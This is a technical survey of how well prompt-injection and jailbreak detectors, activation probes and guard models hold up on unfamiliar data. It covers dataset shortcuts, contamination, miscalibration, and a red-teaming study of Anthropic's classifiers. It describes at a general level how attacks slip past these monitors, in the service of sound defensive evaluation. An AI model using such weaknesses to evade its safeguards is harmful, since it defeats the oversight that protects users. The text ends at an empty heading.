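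Based on the published counts, scoring each prompt only by the share of malicious prompts in its source dataset would give an AUC of about 0.97, well above the 0.912 that the Llama-3.1-8B probe achieved on datasets it had not trained on. An AUC of 0.996 under cross-validation is therefore weak evidence that a probe can recognise attacks.

The activations contain information about which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin trained another classifier to identify the dataset from the activations that the main probe reads, and it was right 89.1% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. Accuracy rose to 96.6% with features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

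### Evidence against a simple shortcut

The probes could have relied on recognising datasets, but three of Fomin's results suggest that this is not the whole explanation.

The first comes from five datasets that contain both malicious and harmless prompts. Knowing that a prompt comes from one of them doesn't settle its label, yet accuracy was still 12.5 points lower when the dataset was missing from training. A probe could still benefit from training on the same dataset, because it can learn that dataset's style and labelling rules. (Fomin excluded BIPIA, a sixth mixed dataset that is 95% malicious, and reports a gap of 41.1 points with it included. That figure must come from a different set-up. Accuracy on BIPIA was 63.1% in the main results, so its gap can't exceed 36.9 points, and averaging it with 12.5 can't give 41.1.)

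The second result comes from removing features that looked like shortcuts. If w_j is the weight of feature j in a probe trained on all the data, and w_j^(−i) is its weight when dataset i is missing, the feature's retention is

r_j = min_i w_j^(−i) / w_j

A low retention means that the feature's weight comes largely from one dataset. Of the 50 features with the largest weights in a Llama-3.1-8B probe, 14 had a retention of 0.5 or less. A cutoff of 0.3 gives 7 features, and a cutoff of 0.7 gives 28. Removing the 14 features lowered the average AUC on unseen mixed datasets only slightly, from 0.867 to 0.866.

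Fomin concludes that other features make up for the missing ones, and doesn't claim that the identified shortcuts cause the gap. The experiment doesn't rule out dataset recognition as a cause of the gap either, because the autoencoder has 131,072 features and many other features may reveal the same datasets.

Finally, Fomin tried seven standard remedies. The table gives the change in accuracy on unseen datasets.

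| Remedy | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Train the probe so that a second classifier can't identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give prompts from large datasets less weight | −1.0 |
| Do the same more mildly | −0.5 |
| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless prompts | −0.1 to 0.0 |
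| Remove 22 shortcut features (Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 |

Removing the 16 directions raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one dataset of email injections but lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Information about a prompt's dataset therefore seems to overlap with information about its harmfulness, which would make it hard to remove one and keep the other. However, the remedies were unlikely to close the whole 8.4-point gap through accuracy alone, because that gap is a difference in AUC.

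### Scores from 17 different probes

Fomin computed a single AUC for the leave-one-dataset-out test by pooling the scores of 17 probes, each tested on a different dataset. Pooling can lower the AUC even if every probe ranks its own test prompts well.

Suppose one probe scores malicious prompts 0.9 and harmless ones 0.6, while another scores them 0.4 and 0.1. Each has an AUC of 1 on its own dataset. When the scores are pooled, the second probe's malicious prompts rank below the first probe's harmless ones. If the groups are the same size, malicious prompts outscore harmless ones in only three quarters of the pairs, so the pooled AUC is 0.75. Cross-validation largely avoids this problem because each of its five probes trains on nearly the same mixture of data.

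Montoya Perez, Airola and colleagues (2018), in *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis*, warn that pooling can bias AUC badly in this way. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, explain why the bias is usually downward. Leaving out a malicious item makes the remaining training data slightly less malicious, so the classifier gives that item a lower score than it should. In their simulations with random labels, logistic regression had an average AUC of 0.23 instead of 0.5.

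Fomin's data have the same imbalance. About 39% of the training prompts are malicious when BIPIA is left out, compared with 52% when a large harmless dataset is left out. But Fomin gave both classes equal total weight in training, which should cancel most of this effect. The probes still differ in other ways. The threshold that gave the best F1 ranged from 0.01 on BIPIA and Deepset to 0.73 on Jayavibhav. BIPIA's low threshold is weak evidence of a difference, since flagging everything in a dataset that is 95% malicious gives an F1 of 0.98. Deepset's is stronger evidence, because most of its prompts are harmless.

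The published figures don't show how much of the 8.4 points comes from pooling, but pooling can't explain all of the results. Each accuracy in the table of six datasets comes from one probe, so the drops of 16 to 25 points don't depend on pooling. The AUC within single mixed datasets, which was as low as 0.655 on BIPIA, doesn't depend on it either.

A shift in scores also causes problems in practice if it comes from the prompts rather than from differences between probes. A company usually sets one threshold for all its traffic, so a probe that gives low scores to every prompt from a new source will miss attacks from that source, even if it scores them higher than the source's harmless prompts.

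### What counts as malicious?

Datasets also differ in what they label malicious. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) uses a script to insert either a harmful or a harmless request into the same injection text, and labels the text malicious only if the request is harmful. A dataset built for detecting injections would label both versions malicious, because both contain a hidden instruction.

The opposite conflict arises when a user openly asks for something harmful. Such a request hides no instruction, and *PromptShield* (2025) uses ordinary chatbot conversations only as harmless examples for an injection detector. *How to Prevent Prompt Injections*, from the software company deepset, defines an injection more broadly, as a prompt that tricks a model into writing something its provider didn't intend, such as hate speech. These choices affect what detectors flag. On the plain harmful requests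 in Fomin's data, an injection detector from ProtectAI flagged none, while Meta's Llama Guard flagged 97.4%.

Under cross-validation, a probe can learn each dataset's labeling rule. When a dataset is left out of training, the probe has to apply rules learned from the others, and its accuracy falls where those rules conflict with the left-out dataset's rule. The part of the accuracy gap that comes from these conflicts is not inflation in the cross-validation score.

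Jayavibhav, which has the largest gap in the table, may be an example. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) warns that some of its "benign" prompts may still trigger toxic output. A later experiment in *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) compared Jayavibhav's malicious prompts with harmless prompts from a common pool. A Llama-3.1-8B probe that had not trained on Jayavibhav had an AUC of 0.954. The malicious prompts are evidently easy to recognise, so false alarms on Jayavibhav's own harmless prompts may account for most of the errors behind the 69.1% accuracy. Changing the threshold would barely have improved F1, as one would expect if some of those prompts are harmful by the other datasets' standards, although they could also just be difficult to classify.

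Another example is LLMail-Inject, a collection of emails that participants in a public contest wrote to attack an AI assistant. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) classifies 104,583 submissions as injections, 9,452 as not injections and 23,911 as unclear. Fomin treated all 9,998 emails in a sample as malicious, and the probe flagged 71.4% of them. If the sample has the same mix as the full collection, up to a quarter of its emails may not be attacks.

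Researchers often accept a dataset's original labels without checking them. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) describes keeping these labels as standard practice when combining datasets. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) instead relabelled prompts from nine datasets because translating the old labels into a common set of categories introduced errors. People can also disagree with the labels of a single dataset. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators agreed with the original labels of WildGuardMix, a widely used safety dataset, on 72.5% of prompts. They changed the label from safe to harmful on 15.2% of prompts and from harmful to safe on 12.3%.

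Disputed labels can't explain every failure. Fomin's Llama-3.1-8B probe caught only 42.8% of the harmful requests in HarmBench when that dataset was left out of training. Llama Guard flagged 97.4% of the requests in HarmBench and a similar dataset, AdvBench, combined. Even if all its misses were in HarmBench, it would have flagged about 94% of that dataset. Most HarmBench requests are therefore recognisably harmful, including many that the probe missed.

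### Jailbreak detectors tested on plain requests

Testing on new sources can unintentionally change the task. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) combined nine sources of harmful prompts. Under a random split, five simple classifiers that count words or short character sequences had F1 scores of about 0.96. When the researchers trained them on four sources and tested them on the other five, F1 fell to between 0.11 and 0.42.

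The four training sources consist mainly of jailbreaks, while the five test sources consist mainly of plain harmful requests. A classifier that had learned to recognise role-play and other disguises would miss these plain requests, so its recall would be low even if it could recognise new jailbreaks well.

The test set is also 97% malicious, so a program that flagged every prompt would have an F1 of 0.985. The researchers' fine-tuned language model, Gemma-2-2B, scored 0.795. The same model scored 0.997 after training on the random split, but that training set draws on all nine sources and probably includes most of the test prompts.

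*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) used separate test sets for harmful requests (one) and injections (two), all from sources that were not in the training data. The best detector depended on the test set. An average over all three would have hidden this, just as a pooled AUC hides the differences between Fomin's datasets.

### How strict is a leave-one-dataset-out test?

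A deployed classifier would normally be trained on all the available datasets, and some of the traffic it classifies would resemble them. Testing on a dataset that was entirely left out of training can therefore underestimate the classifier's performance in deployment, as splitting by family can for malware classifiers. A company could also train on harmless prompts from its own users, which should reduce false alarms like those on the Enron emails.

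The test can also be too easy if related datasets remain in the training data. When Fomin left AdvBench out of training but kept HarmBench, the Llama-3.1-8B probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench prompts. Leaving out both at once reduced average recall on the two from 71.1% to 44.6%. In the same test, accuracy on jailbreaks and on injections hidden in outside material fell by about one point or less.

Copied prompts are another problem. Fomin found that 10.5% of prompts had exact copies in other datasets, all of them from datasets that contain only harmless prompts. When one of those datasets is left out of training, the probe may still train on copies of its prompts. Removing the copies would probably increase the number of false alarms in the test.

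### Probes trained on a single source of harm

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, ran a harsher test by training each probe on one malicious and one harmless dataset. The harmless prompts were ordinary instructions from Alpaca, and the malicious ones came from either BeaverTails or ForbiddenQuestions. Accuracy on held-out prompts from the same two datasets was above 98% for all seven language models.

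The researchers then tested the probes on two datasets of only malicious prompts, HarmBench and AdvBench, and one of only harmless prompts, Dolly. The table shows the percentage of prompts the probes flagged in each dataset for three of the models.

| Language model | Malicious training data | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTails | 14.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
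| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.8 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTails | 20.8 | 16.5 | 21.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 10.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTails | 16.0 | 30.5 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ForbiddenQuestions | 11.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

Wang and colleagues summarise the loss of accuracy as 15 to 99 points, but their full results include losses as small as 4 points on Dolly. The losses on the two harmful datasets range from 56 to 99 points.

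When trained on ForbiddenQuestions, the Gemma-3-27B probe flagged 10% of the harmless prompts and none of the HarmBench prompts. A poorly chosen threshold can't explain this result, because no threshold makes a useful classifier flag harmless prompts more often than harmful ones. The failure resembles that of the Android detectors when researchers swapped the app markets. The probe may have learned to associate questions with harm and instructions with harmlessness. AdvBench consists of instructions, such as one to suggest ways of obtaining firearms illegally, so its prompts look more like Alpaca's than like those in ForbiddenQuestions.

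Wang and colleagues tested for such clues in several ways:

- **Counting words.** A naive Bayes classifier, which uses only the frequencies of words and short phrases, had an accuracy of 84% to 100% on prompts from the datasets it trained on. A high score on this test therefore doesn't require any understanding of harm.
- **Removing the harm.** GPT-4o replaced the harmful words in malicious prompts and kept the grammar, for example by changing a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. Probes that had trained on the malicious originals flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions.
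- **Changing the wording.** When GPT-4o also rephrased these harmless versions, the probes flagged at most 17% of them.
- **Adding trigger words.** On harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, the probes flagged 40% to 80%.

These controls are good evidence that the probes relied on phrasing and vocabulary, but not that all probes must. The harmless training prompts came from a single dataset and none were phrased like attacks, so training did not penalize relying on phrasing. Wang and colleagues got similar results with other types of classifier and concluded that the weakness is inherent in probing, but those classifiers had the same confounded training data. A fairer test would use probes trained on matched pairs, such as those in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, where only the request differs.

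More varied training data seem to help. Fomin's Llama-3.1-8B probe, trained on 16 other datasets, caught 90.8% of AdvBench, while the best result for that model here was 41.7%. Fomin's training data included HarmBench, though, which accounts for some of the difference.

The test prompts weren't too difficult, either. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the language models whether each prompt was safe, the models correctly labelled at least 96.5% of HarmBench and AdvBench as harmful and at least 99.8% of Alpaca and Dolly as harmless. Both harmful datasets are public, so developers may have used them in refusal training, which would make this comparison too favourable to the models.

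### Asking the model to classify the prompt

If a model can recognise harm when asked, asking it might also make its activations easier for a probe to use. David and Fomin added a short instruction after the user's prompt and read the activations at the end of that instruction. One version told the model to begin its answer by classifying the input as malicious or benign. Another used the meaningless labels A and B, and a third only asked the model to read the message carefully. The software removes the instruction before the model answers, so the reply to the user doesn't change.

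The leave-one-dataset-out test used 13 datasets, nine of which contain malicious prompts. Each of the nine has its own AUC, calculated on its malicious prompts against a common pool of harmless ones. The table gives the average change, in points, compared with a probe that used no added text. Recall is measured at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Added instruction | Llama-3.1-8B, AUC | Qwen3.5-9B, AUC | Gemma-4-12B, AUC | Llama, recall | Qwen, recall | Gemma, recall |
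|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read carefully | −0.44 | +0.76 | +0.61 | −9.1 | +4.7 | +17.3 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.61 | +1.18 | +2.71 | −8.4 | +4.2 | +17.6 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.82 | +0.59 | +3.23 | +19.6 | +4.5 | +24.2 |

The improvement in AUC doesn't depend on putting a word like "malicious" into the input, since the arbitrary labels "A" and "B" worked about as well. For Llama, however, only the meaningful labels improved recall at a low false positive rate, which matters more than AUC for a filter that runs on every prompt. David and Fomin consider the size of this recall improvement uncertain because recall at a 1% false positive rate varies a lot.

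The 3.82 points can't be subtracted from the earlier gap of 8.4 because David and Fomin left out BIPIA, InjecAgent and LLMail-Inject, used a different AUC and didn't run cross-validation. Their AUC still combines scores from different probes, and they caution that the changes are more reliable than the absolute values.

Better probes helped about as much as the added instruction. With no added text, the Llama probe that reads activations at a single position had an average AUC of 0.898, and probes that combine activations from the whole prompt scored between 0.920 and 0.934 on the same layer. Most of the added instructions raised the whole-prompt probes' scores further. The gap that Fomin measured is therefore partly due to using simple probes and may be smaller for other classifiers.

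With the instruction to classify prompts as malicious or benign, the single-position Llama probe caught an average of 51% of malicious prompts at a 1% false positive rate, up from 31% without it. Recall ranged from about 30% on Deepset and Jayavibhav to 94% on AdvBench. These figures use a threshold that produces exactly 1% false positives on the test data, but a developer has to choose the threshold before seeing new prompts. On the Enron emails, a threshold of 0.5 flagged 17.4% of harmless messages.

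## Do released guard models do worse on newly written prompts?

Most released guard models score lower on newly written prompts than on public benchmarks. The cause is uncertain, because the new prompts in the published comparisons also differ in kind from the old ones. Fomin could leave a dataset out when training the probes in the last section. Outsiders can't do that with a finished guard, and they often don't know which public prompts its developer trained it on, but they can write new prompts to test it.

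### When the benchmark is in the training data

Benchmark contamination occurs when a model trains on material from a benchmark that people later use to evaluate it. Like a bad train-test split, it can inflate the model's score. A researcher who splits a dataset badly has both parts and can split it again, but contamination arises in somebody else's training run, so an outsider can get an inflated score even when using a public benchmark as its creators intended.

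Public safety data are often reused, but some datasets are reused more than others. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared a collection of safety training data with three benchmarks. The collection contained 196 of 1,000 test prompts from BeaverTails, nearly all word for word, but only 2 of 520 from AdvBench and 3 of 200 from XSTest.

*PromptSleuth* (2025) shows how misleading a detector's score can be after training on the benchmark. Prompt Guard 2, a small detector from Meta, missed 177 malicious prompts in a dataset, but classified every prompt correctly after fine-tuning on the same dataset. The researchers then changed the content of the malicious prompts but kept their structure, and the fine-tuned detector missed 85 out of 100.

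Overlap doesn't always matter this much. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, searched their own guard's training data for benchmark prompts and found overlap with 21.3% of the test prompts in Aegis 2.0, a public safety dataset. Removing the 199 exact copies from the test changed F1 from 0.8229 to 0.8230. Removing every prompt that shared at least half of its wording with the training data lowered it to 0.809. The largest change on any benchmark was a fall in recall from 0.806 to 0.784, which came only when they dropped a whole category of attack.

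These small changes may understate the effect of contamination. A test prompt with no copy in the training data can still come from the same source as the training prompts and share their style. The search also compared wording within one language, so it could miss translated copies. It found overlap with 27.1% of a set of Russian injections but 0.07% of the English set, although both sets are translations of the same items.

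### Ten guard models and 145 new prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared old and new prompts directly. The study tested ten guards from seven organisations (counting a community version of Llama Guard as one) on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. The public prompts comprise 800 harmful ones, mostly jailbreaks that people had shared online, and 500 ordinary messages to a chatbot. Of the new prompts, 135 are ones that Young expected a guard to flag and ten are harmless. (Young's list of sources adds up to 100 prompts more than this. The counts here come from the error analysis, which matches the stated total.)

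The study's best-known result, a "57.2% performance degradation", is a drop of 57.2 percentage points in accuracy, from 91.0% to 33.8%. It applies only to Qwen3Guard-8B, the guard with the best overall score.

Accuracy exaggerates the drop for some of the other guards, because 38% of the public prompts are harmless but only 7% of the new ones are. A guard that flagged nothing would score 38.5% on the public prompts and 6.9% on the new ones, a gap of 31.6 points without any change in its behaviour. Recall avoids this problem. If a is a guard's accuracy on a set of prompts and s is the share of harmless prompts it passes, then

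- recall on public prompts = (1300a − 500s) / 800
- recall on new prompts = (145a − 10s) / 135

Young gives s only for both sets combined. Because the new set has only ten harmless prompts, using the combined figure can change the recall on new prompts by at most about seven points. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last two columns are estimates from these formulas.

| Guard | Public accuracy | New accuracy | Harmless prompts passed | Public recall | New recall |
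|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 91.2 | 91 | 30 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1 | 41.5 | 91.8 | 84 | 38 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8 | 24.1 | 89.8 | 49 | 19 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2 | 27.6 | 94.3 | 49 | 23 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8 | 46.9 | 88.0 | 83 | 44 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5 | 29.7 | 95.9 | 34 | 25 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | 97.3 | 22 | 19 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9 | 51.0 | 64.1 | 59 | 50 |
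| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | 65.7 | 50 | 49 |

Qwen3Guard did do worse on the new prompts, and its recall fell slightly more than its accuracy. LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy fell 26 points, but its recall fell very little because it missed most harmful prompts in both sets. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B shows no clear loss in recall either. Young writes that all ten guards did worse on the new prompts, but the results table includes only nine. The missing guard, LlamaGuard-7B, caught 4.5% of all harmful prompts, so its recall had little room to fall.

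Young suggests that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B and LlamaGuard-3-1B may be better choices than Qwen3Guard where new attacks are likely, because their gaps are the smallest. A small gap is weak evidence for choosing a guard, since one that flagged prompts at random would have no gap. Both models got about a third of the harmless prompts wrong. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B handled 49.9% of harmful prompts correctly and let 12.5% through, so it apparently gave no usable label for the remaining third or more. Its results therefore partly measure how well it followed Young's formatting instructions.

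### Were the new prompts the same kind of prompt?

Young deliberately made the new prompts harder. Young describes the public prompts as openly harmful and easy to match to known patterns, and the new ones as requests set in a plausible context. More than half of the 135 new prompts are phrased as academic research or company business. Young also acknowledges writing prompts in styles that seemed likely to succeed.

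Some of the prompts may not be harmful. In one, a customer asks for a refund after the deadline because a grandmother has died. Another asks which household chemicals people should never mix. Young expected the guards to flag both, but a guard trained to block help with serious harm would be right to pass them. The annotators agreed closely on the labels (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), but that only shows they consistently applied Young's rule, which differed from the rules the guards had learned.

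Qwen3Guard's drop therefore reflects harder prompts, a different labelling rule and possibly contamination, and nobody can tell from these data how much each contributed. Young says the results don't prove contamination. New prompts in the style of the old ones would test for it better, but only ten of the 145 were direct requests for something dangerous.

The results of Oblakov and colleagues also suggest that the kind of text matters more than its age. They set aside 156 Russian dialogues and didn't test their guard on them until it was finished. It caught 91% of the attacks, compared with 89% and 79% on two datasets they had used during development. But it raised false alarms on 56% of the chatbot's harmless replies, compared with 4% and 19% on those two datasets. The replies in the new set continued role-plays that users had started as jailbreak attempts, which probably made them look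 suspicious. There were only 71 harmless replies, but that is enough to rule out chance.

### A perfect score and a zero

*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho et al., 2026) reports a more extreme contrast for ProtectAI-v2, a widely used injection detector, which had an F1 of 1.000 on one test and 0.000 on another. The paper takes this as evidence that the detector had memorised public data and couldn't recognise newer attacks.

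The two tests don't support that conclusion. The perfect score comes from 50 prompts that a language model wrote for the researchers' private test, so ProtectAI-v2 can't have memorised them, though the researchers warn that the language model may have reproduced well-known attack patterns. The zero comes from JBB-Behaviors, the 200 prompts of the public benchmark JailbreakBench. Half are harmless and half are plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak or injection.

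ProtectAI-v2 labels each prompt either "safe" or "injection". The harmful requests in JBB-Behaviors, like the plain harmful requests in Fomin's data, contain no injection, so a detector that does this job correctly would flag none of them and score zero. A second detector in the comparison, built to recognise jailbreaks, caught only 8% of the JBB-Behaviors requests, presumably because they aren't jailbreaks either.

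The paper also describes the F1 score of zero incorrectly. It ranks detectors by their best F1 over all thresholds, but flagging all 200 prompts would already give an F1 of 0.67, so the zero must come from a fixed threshold.

GuardNet, the researchers' own detector, had an F1 of 0.92 on the 50 private prompts but only 0.71 on JBB-Behaviors, barely above the score from flagging every prompt. The 0.92 is too favourable because it is the best result from trying many thresholds on those same 50 prompts. At the usual threshold of 0.5, F1 was 0.77.

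### Contracts and other documents

Injection detectors can also fail on attacks that they are clearly meant to catch. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tested eleven released detectors on legal contracts with hidden instructions, comparing each altered contract with its original to control for differences between contracts.

The researchers judged none of the detectors usable. ProtectAI-v2 and three others flagged nearly every contract, while Meta's Prompt Guard models flagged almost none. No detector beat a simple list of text patterns on every measure. An altered contract's score depended strongly on the original's score, so the detectors were reacting largely to the contract itself. A detector trained specifically on injections in documents had the best AUC. ProtectAI-v2's false positive rate was more than ten times the previous version's, so a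 newer release isn't always an improvement.

### Does a guard's confidence warn of failure?

Most guards give a probability as well as a label. If the probabilities became less extreme on unfamiliar material, a company could send the uncertain cases to a person. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested whether this happens with ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Prompt Guard 2.

For each detector, Biswas chose the threshold that flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in one public dataset of injections, and used the same threshold on other kinds of material. The table shows the percentage of attacks each detector missed. "Changed task" means that a sentence in a document, harmless in itself, tells the model to do something other than what the user asked.

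| Detector | Original dataset | Harmful content in a document | Changed task in a document | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 54.8 | 65.0 | 69.3 | 13.6 |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 53.2 | 21.7 | 69.3 | 1.0 |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 83.7 | 90.0 | 96.7 | 8.3 |

The detectors didn't always do worse on unfamiliar material. They missed far fewer jailbreaks than attacks in the original dataset, although both Prompt Guard models also flagged more than 16% of the harmless prompts in the jailbreak dataset. All the material comes from public datasets, so the comparison is between different kinds of attack rather than between old and new attacks. ProtectAI-v2 did well on jailbreaks, with an AUC of 0.986, which is further evidence that its zero on JBB-Behaviors isn't a general failure.

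To measure confidence in the misses, Biswas defined severity. If M is the set of missed attacks and p_i is the probability of an attack that the detector assigned to item i, then

S = (1/|M|) × Σ_{i in M} (1 − p_i)

A severity of 1 means that the detector put the probability of an attack at 0 for every attack it missed. Severity was between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever there were enough misses to calculate it. Much of this is due to the thresholds, because a missed attack has a probability below the threshold t, so severity must exceed 1 − t. For example, the larger Prompt Guard's threshold of 0.004 guarantees a severity above 0.996. Biswas points this out, and adds that the missed attacks had average probabilities of only about 0.001 to 0.007, well below the thresholds in most cases.

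The published rates show how far to trust a low score, which severity can't show because harmless items get low scores too. In the test with changed tasks, 150 of 928 documents (16%) contained an attack. ProtectAI-v2 passed 104 of these and about 469 harmless documents, so 18% of the documents it passed contained an attack. It gave all of them a probability below 0.028. Passing this detector therefore didn't make a document any less likely to contain an attack, despite the low scores.

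The usual measure of such errors is the expected calibration error. A detector is well calibrated if, among items to which it gives a probability of 0.8, about 80% are attacks. To calculate the error, researchers sort N items into bins by score and compare the average score in each bin, conf_b, with the actual share of attacks, acc_b:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |conf_b − acc_b|

where n_b is the number of items in bin b. Biswas warns that this can look good when a detector is confidently missing attacks. The larger Prompt Guard had an error of only 0.062 on documents with harmful content, but 0.907 when Biswas counted only the attacks. The warning is sound, because attacks made up 7% of the items and so could add at most 0.07 to the total.

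The error of 0.907 is harder to interpret because, for attacks alone, the error is 1 minus their average score. A detector that gave every document a probability of 0.07 would be perfectly calibrated on this test, but its error on attacks alone would be 0.93. The same Prompt Guard model ranked these attacks above harmless documents fairly well, with an AUC of 0.894.

Whether a new threshold would help depends on that ranking. When Biswas reset the thresholds to flag 1% of the harmless documents, the three detectors still missed 68% to 100% of the attacks in documents. Biswas also asked a general language model to look for injections. It missed 80.5% of the changed-task attacks at its original threshold, but its AUC was 0.909, so a better threshold could catch many of them.

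Guard models for harmful content have similar problems with confidence. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested nine guards on 12 benchmarks and found them overconfident, with large calibration errors on jailbreaks. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) compared the smallest Qwen3Guard's confidence in its labels with how often they were right, on familiar and unfamiliar formats. The calibration error was between 2 and 9 percentage points on eight standard tests, but between 39 and 49 points on logs of an AI agent's actions and on tests where the guard had to apply rules given with the input.

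F1 also fell, from 66–86 on the standard tests to 4–57 on the others. Much of that loss probably comes from the change of task, since the guard's developers trained it to judge single prompts and replies. But the guard's confidence didn't fall with its accuracy, so having a person check only the uncertain cases would have missed many of the errors. Pham and colleagues reduced the calibration error to 6–10 points by fine-tuning the guard on 1,000 cases, each rewritten in several formats, and penalising overconfidence during training.

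## What would a sound test require, and do developers' published figures meet it?

A reader can't tell from a misuse classifier's score alone whether the score is inflated. This matters for release decisions in late 2026. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Anthropic's Fable 5 without its safeguards would be as good at hacking as Mythos, which the company decided in April not to release to the general public.

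### Six facts to look for

To judge a score, a reader needs to know:

- the dates of the training and test data
- whether training and test prompts share templates or authors
- where the harmful and the harmless prompts came from, and whether the source gives away the label
- which data the developer used to choose the threshold, and whether the developer fixed it before the test
- how common harmful prompts are in the test and in deployment, since precision depends on this
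- recall and the false positive rate for each month, with the number of prompts behind them

The reader also has to know what the developer counts as harmful, or none of these facts will help much.

### One log, three splits

Suppose a company has a year's log of prompts users sent to its chatbot, in which reviewers have labelled 400 jailbreaks a month and many more harmless prompts. Both classes come from the same log, so a classifier can't tell them apart by their source. The numbers are invented, but a company with such a log could run the test as follows.

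1. Group the jailbreaks by template, so that two prompts belong together if they match once the harmful request is removed. Group the harmless prompts by user.
2. Use the prompts from October to December as the test set throughout. It has 1,200 jailbreaks and 100,000 harmless prompts.
3. For the random split, divide the whole year's prompts into five parts at random. Score each test prompt with a classifier trained on the four parts that don't contain it.
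4. For the time-ordered split, train only on prompts from January to September.
5. For the group-disjoint split, repeat step 3 but divide the templates and users into five parts instead of the individual prompts.
6. Cut all the training sets to the same size. Choose each classifier's threshold on harmless prompts held back from its training data, so that it flags 0.1% of them, and don't change it afterwards.

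Of the 1,200 test jailbreaks, 840 use templates that were in circulation before October and 360 use new ones. The table gives recall in percent.

| Split | Old templates | New templates | All jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 98 | 98 | 98.0 |
| Time-ordered | 96 | 60 | 85.2 |
| Group-disjoint | 70 | 70 | 70.0 |

Recall is 12.8 points higher under the random split than under the time-ordered one. Old templates account for 1.4 of those points (they make up 70% of the jailbreaks, and their recall differs by 2 points), and new templates account for the other 11.4. Under the random split, the classifier trained on other prompts that used the new templates, and nobody could have collected those prompts by September.

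If the company plans to leave its classifier unchanged for three months, all 12.8 points are inflation. If it plans to retrain every month, it should also retrain monthly in the test, using only prompts older than those in that month's test. If recall were then 92%, 6 of the points would be inflation and the other 6.8 would be decay that retraining prevents.

The group-disjoint result of 70% shows how much the classifier depends on having seen a template before, but it isn't a forecast, because most attackers in this log reuse old templates. The result also helps explain the 60% in the time-ordered test. Neither classifier had trained on the new templates, but the group-disjoint one had seen other templates from the same months and caught 10 points more. Recent examples therefore help even with templates missing from the training data.

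Monthly results show a decline that the average hides. If new templates make up 15% of jailbreaks in October, 30% in November and 45% in December, recall in the time-ordered test falls from 90.6% to 85.2% and then 79.8%. With 400 jailbreaks a month, the random error in each monthly figure is about 3 to 4 points either way, and more if many of the prompts share a template. If new templates keep spreading, the company should expect recall below 79.8% in January.

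The time-ordered classifier's precision is 91% in this test, but it would be about 8% in real traffic if only one prompt in 10,000 were a jailbreak.

### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers that guard Anthropic's models against requests for help with weapons of mass destruction. One reads the user's prompt, and the other reads the model's answer as the model writes it. Language models generated much of the training data by writing harmful and harmless examples to fit a list of rules called a constitution.

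The researchers tested a chemical-weapons version of the classifiers on jailbreaks aimed at ten questions. They kept the techniques behind 5,681 of these jailbreaks out of the training data, so the split is group-disjoint by technique. The model refused over 95% of the held-out attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them.

The 95% may be slightly too high because the researchers chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in their jailbreak dataset, within limits on false positives elsewhere. Fitting two thresholds to thousands of prompts probably made little difference. A larger concern is that the techniques were new only to the classifier that reads prompts. The classifier that reads answers did better on the held-out attacks than on familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest that these attacks often damaged the model's answers and so made them look more suspicious.

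The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 live conversations. That is about 19 conversations, so the margin of error is nearly 0.2 points either way.

Anthropic also paid outsiders to red-team, or attack, a prototype. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. Nobody got the prototype to answer all ten target questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The low refusal rate comes from a later system with a narrower constitution, so the two best-known results come from different classifiers.

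The red-teaming data also show why an attack success rate can't be read as a miss rate. The prototype's classifiers reduced the success rate from about 14% to 0.5% on a sample of the testers' prompts. They therefore stopped about 96% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, not 99.5%.

### One system under both tests

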